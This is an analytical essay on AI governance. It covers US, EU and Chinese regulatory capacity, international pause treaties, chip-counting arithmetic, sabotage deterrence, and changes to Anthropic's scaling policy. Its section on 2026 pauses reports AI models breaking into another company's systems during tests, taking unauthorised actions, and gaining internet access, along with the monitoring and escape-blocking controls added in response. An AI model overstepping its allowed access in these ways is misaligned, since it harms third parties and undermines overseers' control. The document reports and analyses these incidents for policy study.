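*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would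 in effect formalise what the administration already does. Both bills leave the testing to independent organisations.

The SAFE AI Act would add most to the government's capacity. Its sponsors, the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would have to meet government safety standards and would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow or the resources used to build frontier models. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research.

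The draft addresses all five parts of capacity, but they would take effect at different times. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders to halt would begin almost immediately, while most of the other measures would start after 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a company but would have few people inside companies to tell it when that was necessary.

The three bills will also lapse if they have not passed before a new Congress sits in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control that Congress. Only the SAFE AI Act has formal support from both parties, and it has just one Republican backer.

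### The European Union and China

The European Union has the legal authority that the US federal government lacks. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test these models and protect them against theft, to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and to report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater (Compliance Hub, 2026). Three per cent is at least fifteen times the largest share of revenue that a company can be fined for a single violation of SB 53. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to withdraw it from the European market.

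The AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, is more than a token body but small for the job. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. The staff also have duties other than supervising frontier models.

The European Union's main weakness is its limited power over foreign developers, which more staff would not fix. The leading frontier developers are American and Chinese, and the AI Act applies to models that companies place on the European market. The Commission could withdraw a model from that market, and the developer could lose many customers, but the Commission could not enter a data centre in Texas and stop the next training run. A company that expected AGI to be worth far more than its European sales might accept the loss.

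China has more direct control over its developers. It already registers algorithms and chatbots, as Hadfield notes, and companies need official clearance before they offer chatbots to the public. Its regulators can also act abruptly against large firms, as they did in November 2020, when they stopped the payments company Ant Group from going public two days before trading was due to begin. If the leadership decided to halt a training run, it would not need the equivalent of the 60 Senate votes that most US bills require.

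But China built its registration system largely to control what chatbots tell the public, and a model that answers political questions correctly may still be impossible to control. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. Such standards could cover training and internal use as well as release. So far this is an announcement, and it leaves open who would do the testing and whether regulators could tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

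### Whether Washington could order a slowdown now

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. A week after the letter, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* made a stronger claim. The government, it argued, could already require American companies to slow down, with little time to set up the rules and essentially no further preparation. It described four ways of doing so:

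- **A temporary pause.** Companies would have to spend all their computing power on serving existing models to outside customers, which would leave none for training new ones.
- **Quotas for computing power.** A company might have to use at least 70 per cent for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes, leaving 5 per cent for improving capabilities.
- **Older models for AI research.** Companies could use AI to help with AI research only if the model had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
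- **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors with the access of an employee would estimate the danger each company was creating, and the government would set a maximum.

The options make different demands on a regulator. To enforce the pause, an inspector mainly has to find out what the computers are doing, and the AI Futures Project thinks harsh penalties and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to enforce even the quotas. The rule that companies must publish their safety research lets regulators manage with little expertise. They would struggle to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, but a company that has to share its safety results with every rival has little reason to present capabilities research as safety research.

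The limit on risk would require far more knowledge. In the project's example, development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover, and careful regulation could reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project calculates that three companies could then be allowed an average risk of roughly 1 per cent a month each. This is consistent with a period of 18 months, in which three companies would run the risk 54 times, for a total of about 42 per cent. If the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months, the allowance would have to fall to about 0.6 per cent. An assessor would need to tell those two figures apart, yet the project concedes that existing outside assessments are all lacking in some way. It cites as an example a report by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, which estimates no probabilities. It also admits that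 a government could more easily abuse a system based on assessors' judgement.

### The legal objection

A commenter on the AI Futures Project post, apparently named Charlie Sanders, replied that no law lets anyone do this. No statute mentions limits on training or on the use of computing power, so the president would have to interpret an old one broadly. One option is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that it did not authorise peacetime tariffs, and counted the lack of any precedent against the president. Another is the Defense Production Act, but the president would be using it to restrict data centres when its purpose is to increase factory production.

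A new statute would take time. Sanders cites two cases in which Congress acted quickly after a disaster. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts about eight months after Enron collapsed, and the Dodd-Frank Act on banks about 15 months after the financial crisis. An agency then usually needs 12 to 24 months to write a rule and consult the public, and a judge can suspend the rule. Sanders concludes that an enforceable rule is four to six years away, while the AI Futures Project's members expect AI to fully automate coding sometime between 2027 and 2030.

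Another commenter answered that in an emergency Congress can go from a draft to a signed law in days, and that the executive had already given orders to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 without any law authorizing it to do so. Sanders thought a plan that depended on breaking the constitution made the AI safety movement look childish.

Sanders is right about current law, and the AI Futures Project partly concedes the point. It acknowledges in its post that some of the proposals may need congressional approval, and that creating an agency able to compel audits may require legislation. "Could already require" is therefore true of the practical means of slowing companies down, but doubtful as a claim about legal authority.

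The estimate of four to six years is weaker. The two fast laws and the usual time for a rule add up to 20 to 39 months, so the rest has to come from funding, hiring, lawsuits and slower politics. Congress can also shorten the process by writing a prohibition into the statute, or by giving an official emergency powers, as the SAFE AI Act would. Past emergencies suggest that Congress acts faster when it relies on existing departments than when it creates new regulators. It passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and the bank rescue of 2008 about two weeks after the Treasury asked for it. Both laws mainly gave powers or money to existing departments. Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank created new regulators and took much longer.

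A ban on further training resembles the emergency laws, while a system of expert risk assessment resembles the slower ones. Europe's experience with the AI Act suggests that Sanders's figure is realistic for a risk assessment system. Even the SAFE AI Act, if the president signed it in January 2027, would not take full effect until July 2028. According to Sanders, the AI Futures Project's model puts the full automation of coding a month earlier, in June 2028.

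Other readers objected that the post relies on auditors who can see what an employee sees, when the only working example they knew of was METR's access to Anthropic, which Anthropic can revoke. One pointed out that bank examiners have a statutory right to enter banks and can arrive unannounced. That reader thought deep access already works technically but lacks a law to stop the company from ending it.

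### What is weak and what is only unused

The table applies the distinction between weak and unused capacity to the task of stopping a country's own developers from building AGI before they know how to do it safely. The European column also covers foreign developers, because most of the leading developers are based outside Europe.

| Part of capacity | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
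| Legal authority | Weak, but Congress could supply it quickly | Strong over models on its market, weak over training abroad | Strong and mostly unused for this purpose |
| Expertise and staff | Weak in civilian agencies | Weak for the size of the task | Unclear for risks of losing control |
| Access to companies | Weak, since the deepest access is voluntary | Strong on paper and only months old | Strong in principle, with registration aimed at public services |
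| Power to enforce | Strong and mostly unused | Strong fines, but no reach into foreign data centres | Strong and mostly unused for this purpose |
| Speed | Fast for pledges and emergency laws, slow for new agencies | Slow | Fast for orders, untested for the new legislation |

The second premise of the racing argument is false in the United States when applied to a crude halt. There are few frontier developers, the government knows who they are, and they depend on large data centres. Courts and police can enforce a clear prohibition, and Congress has passed emergency laws within weeks. The premise looks even weaker in China. Neither government has decided to stop, which is a matter of will rather than capacity.

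The premise is much closer to the truth for finer regulation, in which officials let safe work continue and stop the rest. That takes staff, access and tested methods, and neither government is likely to have enough of them before 2028 even if it starts now. A supporter of racing can reasonably object that a crude halt is only useful if something better follows it, and that the shock that creates the political will may come after the dangerous system exists. These are good reasons to doubt that governments will act in time, but they do not make action impossible, and a careful developer who assumes they do is making a prediction about politics.

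The American government could probably stop its own AI companies, but the AI Futures Project's estimates suggest that this would gain only about a year if no other country did the same. The project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It thinks China would take longer than that to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods.

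## Whether a slowdown could be checked and enforced between countries

An American pause can last longer only if China pauses too, and even then other countries could continue. Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic than the AI Futures Project about the United States pausing alone, and expect a Chinese company to catch up in around six months. They would expect the next closest country to catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere.

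### Why states are harder to regulate than companies

Carlsmith describes how approval could work inside one country. A company that wants to take a dangerous step sends a government agency a safety case, which is a documented argument that the step is safe. The agency's staff read the company's secrets, keep them from its competitors and decide whether the company may go ahead. Aviation regulators do much the same when they certify aircraft. The companies do not have to trust one another, because the state can punish any of them for lying.

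No agency has authority over states, so if a government breaks a treaty, only other governments can punish it, and they take on some loss or danger by doing so. Inspections could also leak research methods. Suppose the United States asked an international body to approve its next model, and some of the body's staff were Chinese or secretly worked for China. American officials would assume that the methods behind the model would reach Beijing at once. If China also had a hidden project, those methods would speed it up, so approving safe work in the open could shorten the pause for everyone.

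Rivals could avoid the problem by sharing all their methods, but the leader would then lose any advantage its algorithms gave it. They could also stop altogether, which would expose few secrets but rule out safety research on more capable systems. That research is much of what Carlsmith wants a pause for. He hopes AI systems might one day evaluate a safety case without revealing its contents to a rival.

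### Counting chips

Inspectors could look for the chips that frontier AI needs, which come from few makers and run in buildings that are hard to hide. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws roughly 150 megawatts, and satellites and electricity records can reveal a site of that size. McGinnis's 2010 worry about research in a garage does not apply to frontier AI, at least for now.

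New chips are easier to track than those that companies have already sold. To find the old ones, Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, compulsory reporting, data on power use, intelligence work and tips from insiders. Inspectors would then need continuing physical access, because methods for checking a chip's use remotely are immature. Voluntary declarations would not be enough, since each of the two powers would assume that the other was hiding chips. Tracking only new chips until they vastly outnumbered the old ones would not be enough either, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

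A nearly complete count of the world's AI chips can still miss a serious project. If inspectors find 98 per cent of the chips and the leading developer owns a fifth of the total, the missing 2 per cent could supply a project a tenth of the leader's size.

American export controls use the same bottleneck for competitive advantage, and they may weaken it. In November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought the Chinese were probably many years behind. If they succeed, though, monitoring ASML and TSMC would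 no longer be enough to count new chips, and a treaty would also require inspectors inside Chinese factories.

### How fast a small project catches up

The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance keeps falling as researchers improve their algorithms. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that it halves about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. If the leader pauses and a hidden project does not, the hidden project can catch up without acquiring more chips, by improving its algorithms until the chips it has are enough.

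A project with 10 per cent of the leader's computing power catches up when the requirement has fallen to a tenth. Three halvings reduce it to 12.5 per cent and four to 6.25 per cent, so the answer lies between 24 and 32 months. The exact number of halvings is the base-2 logarithm of 10, or about 3.32. If *h* is the halving time and *s* is the project's share of the leader's computing power, then:

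catch-up time = *h* × log₂(1/*s*)

With a halving time of 8 months, a 10 per cent project needs 8 × 3.32, or about 27 months, and a 1 per cent project needs 8 × 6.64, or about 53 months. The table covers other halving times, including 5 and 14 months, which are the ends of the estimate's interval, and 4 months, which would mean research goes twice as fast as the central estimate.

| Halving time | Catch-up time with 10% of the leader's computing power | Catch-up time with 1% |
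|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 13 months | 27 months |
| 5 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 14 months | 47 months | 93 months |

Halving the speed of research doubles the length of the pause. Better inspection helps less than one might expect, because the pause grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which inspectors reduce a hidden project's chips. At the central rate, finding nine-tenths of the chips lengthens the pause by 27 months, and finding nine-tenths of the remainder adds another 27.

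The 8-month estimate is becoming dated, because it comes from language models published between 2012 and 2023, before AI systems did much of the research themselves. Scher and colleagues use a threefold improvement per year, or a halving every 7.6 months, but they take that figure from the same study, so it doesn't independently confirm the estimate. Automated research could shorten the halving time to 4 months or less. A pause would lengthen it, since fewer people would be working on capabilities and they need a lot of computing power to test ideas. A hidden project with 1 per cent of the leader's chips would struggle to match the pace that a whole industry set.

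Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 7.2 on its own, according to the same study. If the hidden project made a discovery of that size at the start of a pause, it would catch up in about 4 months instead of 27.

The arithmetic assumes that the project starts with everything the leader knew and that its stock of chips stays the same. It also gives the time needed to catch up to where the leader stopped, but AI may become dangerous at a different level. If a dangerous system would take ten times the computing power of the leader's last model, the 10 per cent project would need another 27 months after catching up.

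A government could forbid research on better algorithms. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this within one country, because a serious, well-enforced law deters most people, and governments already prohibit some research on dangerous pathogens and chemical weapons. But the United States might be confident that China was building no new data centres and still not know whether a small state laboratory was improving algorithms on chips that inspectors had missed. Each country might then continue its research in secret because it expected the other to do the same.

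### A treaty on chips and research

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would restrict both. The United States and China would run it through an Executive Council, which other states could join later. Training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal, and training one with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so nobody could train a model like it again, although people could keep using existing ones.

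Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take between two and five years to reach the upper limit, depending on how efficiently their owner used them.

A fixed limit on training runs becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a training run within the limit could achieve what takes 27 times as many operations today. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) therefore proposes an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, that could lower its limit. Scher and colleagues would also let the parties change the limits, but they put more weight on banning research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people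 have the skills to do such research. Governments would monitor compliance by gathering intelligence, interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Treaty members would impose export controls and sanctions on states that stayed outside the treaty and, if these failed, disrupt their projects by other means.

The proposal is for a halt that lasts decades if necessary, and it acknowledges that no government currently has the political will for one. The design is also becoming outdated, because it concentrates on training and assumes the halt begins before any AI can do much AI research itself. Once such a system exists, inspectors have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which is far more intrusive. AI systems already do a growing share of research at the leading companies, so a treaty that started in 2027 would probably need some controls on use from the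 start.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a scheme in which the threat of sabotage deters states from seeking dominance through AI. A state that saw a rival about to gain dominance would sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

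The scheme needs no treaty or inspectors, and Carlsmith grants that it could grow out of the existing rivalry between states. He still finds it dangerously unstable, because it works only as long as no state can defend its projects. States would have good reason to bury or scatter their data centres, and sabotage is little use against hidden laboratories. An attack on a great power's data centres could also start a war.

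Sabotage may be more useful as backing for a treaty. Carlsmith suggests that the parties could deliberately build approved data centres where the other side could destroy them. A government that expelled the inspectors would then have little time to use the site before losing it.

### Earlier cases of restraint

States have often given up technologies that looked too valuable to forgo. They started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Many of the states that abandoned programmes were under pressure from a great power or protected by one.

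The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a closer precedent for the two leading powers. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. Each also let the other station inspectors at the gates of a missile factory, in Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, for 13 years. Monitoring a chip factory would be a similar job. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of testing a forbidden missile, but it had held between enemies for decades.

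The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 without any system of inspection, failed to stop the Soviet weapons programme. The Soviet Union had helped to draft the convention but secretly expanded its programme, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that looked civilian. Anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992. Carlsmith cites this programme as a parallel to secret research on algorithms.

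The missiles were large and came out of known factories. Soviet biological weapons research needed only ordinary-looking laboratories, and scientists could present it as medicine. Inspections might have exposed some of the programme, but inspectors would have had to search many laboratories doing legitimate work. In this respect, AI chips resemble the missiles, while algorithms resemble the biological research.

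### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official talks on AI between the United States and China lapsed for more than two years after May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart them, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). China's commerce ministry said a first AI dialogue took place during trade talks that September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

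Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which each government published a list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes an AI dialogue, with its next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House statement has almost the same wording, so both governments have put these commitments in writing, but the Chinese list mentions no signed text on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication but had not yet signed it.

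Before Trump and Xi met again, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of good practice in testing models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that it involved no commitment to slow development. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish some guardrails, but no details emerged.

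Bessent made the most specific statement the next day, when he told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

None of this limits anybody's training runs, and neither country has agreed to let the other inspect a data centre. The incident channel could still help in an emergency, for example if one government had to convince the other that a runaway AI system was not a deliberate attack. Scher and colleagues propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures, as past arms control did, and building up to the full treaty in stages. The contacts so far could be the start of such a process, but they are equally consistent with two governments that want to manage a race and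 don't intend to end it.

### How long a pause could last, and what it would cost

If the United States and China both wanted a pause and controlled only computing power, the pause could reasonably be expected to last two to four years. At the central rate of progress, the lower figure roughly matches a hidden project with 10 per cent of the leader's computing power, and the upper figure one with 1 per cent. Carlsmith similarly thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing a catastrophe for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer. The table's estimates range widely, from 13 months to nearly eight years, and fast automated research would make the lower end more likely.

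Supporters of racing therefore have good reason to doubt that governments could hold AI back for decades, but less reason to doubt that they could hold it back for long enough to matter. A two-year delay would be four times as long as the lead that Scher and colleagues credit to the United States, and Carlsmith expects the first few years of a pause to be the most valuable for alignment research.

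A pause of that length would require intrusive inspection, but mostly of a few industries. Chip makers would report their sales, and foreign inspectors would work in large data centres. Governments would learn a lot about who uses computing power and for what, but they would not need to monitor ordinary people's computers.

A longer pause would require much more monitoring. Suppose the leader's last model took 100,000 chips to train. If better algorithms halved the number of chips needed every 8 months, a project could match that model with about three chips after ten years. Inspectors cannot track every group of three chips in the world, so they would have to watch the people who might improve the algorithms. Carlsmith calls the surveillance needed to be highly confident that no secret project exists "extremely scary", and much scarier than monitoring chips. Scher and colleagues hope to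 keep the surveillance narrow and non-invasive, but narrower surveillance would give governments less confidence in each other's compliance.

Enforcing a slowdown between countries would also concentrate control over AI. A domestic regulator can approve a model without owning one, but no neutral party exists to do this between states. Carlsmith fears that the work would fall to a single international project, or to one country with the military strength to impose its rules. Democracies might lose their lead by waiting for authoritarian states or sharing secrets with them. He suggests dividing oversight among several bodies and setting expiry dates on their powers.

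Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a careful company to win the race and align its AGI. It helps their own case less, because they think companies are not on track to solve alignment in time, and without alignment nobody would control the result. Their stronger argument is that extinction would be worse than an oppressive treaty, though how persuasive that is depends on how likely one thinks extinction is. A treaty that covered only chips and expired after a few years would avoid most of the surveillance, but the signatories would have to use those years well, because each renewal would mean watching more people.

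## What happens when one developer holds back alone

A careful developer can slow down without waiting for governments, but the third premise of the racing argument is that this only lets someone less careful take the lead. Writers on AI safety were making this point by 2023. One of them, quoted in a comment on the essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, thought a lone halt would probably do nothing about the wider race and would favour the least responsible developers. Anthropic published rules in 2023 for when it would stop on its own, and withdrew the most important of them in 2026 for much the same reason.

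### The promise of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when AI models did little more than chat. Nobody knew what safeguards later models would need, so the company wrote conditional rules. If a model gained a certain ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need a matching set of safeguards against misuse and theft. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined.

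The policy implied a pause whenever safeguards lagged behind models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, quote Anthropic's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models until the risk was acceptable. But the policy always allowed exceptions. Under the first version, Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. The second version allowed more. If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, and would then press the US government to act.

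Anthropic hoped the policy would make safeguards a condition of launching a model, and that other companies would copy it. It also expected that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade rivals and governments to act. It hoped governments would be helping by the time models needed safeguards that no company could provide alone.

The first two hopes largely came true. Anthropic built filters to block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons and put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have done so since. California, New York and the European Union now require something similar.

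This is evidence against the broadest form of the third premise, because Anthropic accepted a rule before its rivals did and they followed. But Anthropic gave up little by following the rule, since it never had to stop training a model to comply.

### What version 3 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version. One of the three reasons it gave was that the evidence of danger had turned out to be unclear (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models come out before such trials finish.

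The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and had turned their attention to competitiveness. The third was that no company could provide some of the later safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND judged that security capable of stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would likely need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose. Instead, it separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do.

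| What happened to it | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Kept as Anthropic's own commitment | ASL-3 safeguards, an officer responsible for compliance, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of procedures |
| Made a recommendation to the industry | Security against theft by states, and a "strong argument" that a model past certain thresholds will not make catastrophe much more likely |
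| Dropped | The implied promise to pause, and safeguards specified two levels ahead |
| Added | A public roadmap of safety goals, which are not binding, reports on overall risk every three to six months, and a promise to try to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost is similar |

Anthropic changed its default for future safeguards without weakening any it already had. Under the old policy, it started from strict future safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two policies would give the same result if everyone knew exactly what competitors were doing, but when nobody is sure, the new policy favours carrying on where the old one favoured caution.

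Anthropic also moved a threshold that matters for racing. It had promised that once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company, it would make a case that the risks were acceptable. In version 3, the threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic commits itself only to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap once a model passes that threshold.

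### The charge of a broken promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, accepted that moving away from an implied pause was its biggest change. He defended the change partly by arguing that the old policy gave Anthropic a bad incentive to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could trigger enormous costs or a pause.

He also said he had always seen voluntary commitments mainly as a route to regulation that would bind everyone, and that sufficient regulation no longer looked likely. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he had worried that weak rules would amount to an honour system, under which people who cared about the risks might leave AI development while others raced ahead.

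Critics answered that Anthropic's employees had repeatedly described the policy as binding, and that some people had made career decisions based on it. They argued that a company has not made a real commitment if it can rewrite it as soon as it becomes hard to keep. Karnofsky conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

The escape clause is a weaker defence than it first appears. The clause required Anthropic to say that a particular rival had passed a threshold without safeguards, which it did not do. Anthropic rewrote the policy before its models reached the higher levels, because it expected that rivals would not match it there. The critics are right that this differs from using a published exception.

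Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They reasoned that once Anthropic could not meet its own standards, it could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option because they had never thought a pause likely and thought that using the escape clause would tempt Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. They valued the new risk reports, which can cover models that only Anthropic's staff use, but noted that the company would mostly be "grading its own homework". They also feared that other companies would weaken their promises without adding any transparency. They argued that if the problem was that no company could act alone, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

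None of this tested whether Anthropic would really have lost its influence by pausing. It changed the policy because it expected to.

### The pauses of 2026

In Scientific American's June article *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa put the chance of any company slowing down at zero and said that Elon Musk would never agree to a slowdown.

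By September two of the leading companies had paused part of their work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August after several of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused again from 20 September to 1 October, stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

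Both companies added controls. OpenAI installed monitoring that alerts staff to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes and stops the model if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. The company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

These pauses provide little evidence about the third premise. Each company had just lost control of a model, and both were reportedly preparing to go public, so they had selfish reasons to stop. Their summer pauses also came close together, which limited what either could lose to the other. Nolan thought each was trying to look more careful than the other without slowing down so much that it lost customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than occasional decisions to slow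 down.

Anthropic's delay in November is a better test, because no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's announcement. Anthropic had decided that its next model required better alignment and security than the company then had, so it delayed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

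Anthropic delayed a model because its safeguards fell short, nine months after dropping its promise to pause in that situation. But this time Anthropic itself chose the standard and the length of the delay. A rival might have matched a known rule, but it could not have planned for this decision.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the pause were only a cover for racing, an employee would expose it.

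### How six weeks becomes two or three days

Lifland estimates that the November delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress, in which better AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. The project estimates a policy's effect by comparing when a given ability arrives with and without the policy. Because the model's assumptions are uncertain, it produces a wide range of possible delays.

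Two to three days is about 6 per cent of six weeks. The rest of the time is not lost, because Anthropic delayed only one stage of the work and carried on with its research. Its researchers can improve their algorithms during the six weeks, so a training run that starts in January should be better than one started in November.

Developers can also improve existing models through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers or actions. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this stage teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a proposed industry-wide limit on pretraining would not cover advances made by other means, such as reinforcement learning.

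A smaller measure that Anthropic announced at the same time could have more effect. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for AI capabilities research. If Anthropic keeps to this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The wait has more effect than the six-week delay because it recurs with every new model and slows the use of AI to improve AI.

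Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a rougher calculation. If we are six model generations away from an AI that nobody can stop, waiting 14 days at each generation gains 84 days, assuming no progress during each wait. Gould and Bostock's figure is lower because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

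Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, and presents it only as a measure of how long dangerous capabilities are delayed. It leaves out how safe those capabilities are when they arrive. Anthropic wanted the six-week delay mainly to protect its model from theft and improve the model's alignment. If better security stops a careless developer from stealing a frontier model, it could deny that developer months of progress. The six weeks might then be worthwhile even if they did not delay dangerous capabilities at all.

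### What rivals learn from a pause

The estimate also leaves out signalling. Williams and Freund thought that a pause under the old policy would have credibly shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. They doubted that admitting an unacceptable risk in a report would have the same effect if the company released the model anyway. A pause is more convincing because the company has to give something up.

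Amodei and Lifland give different estimates of the delay because they are measuring different things. A company may release its next product six weeks late even though dangerous capabilities arrive only three days late. For anyone whose only aim is to slow AI down, that is a large sacrifice for little effect. It is more useful as a signal that the company cares about safety, because a company that did not care would be unlikely to sacrifice so much.

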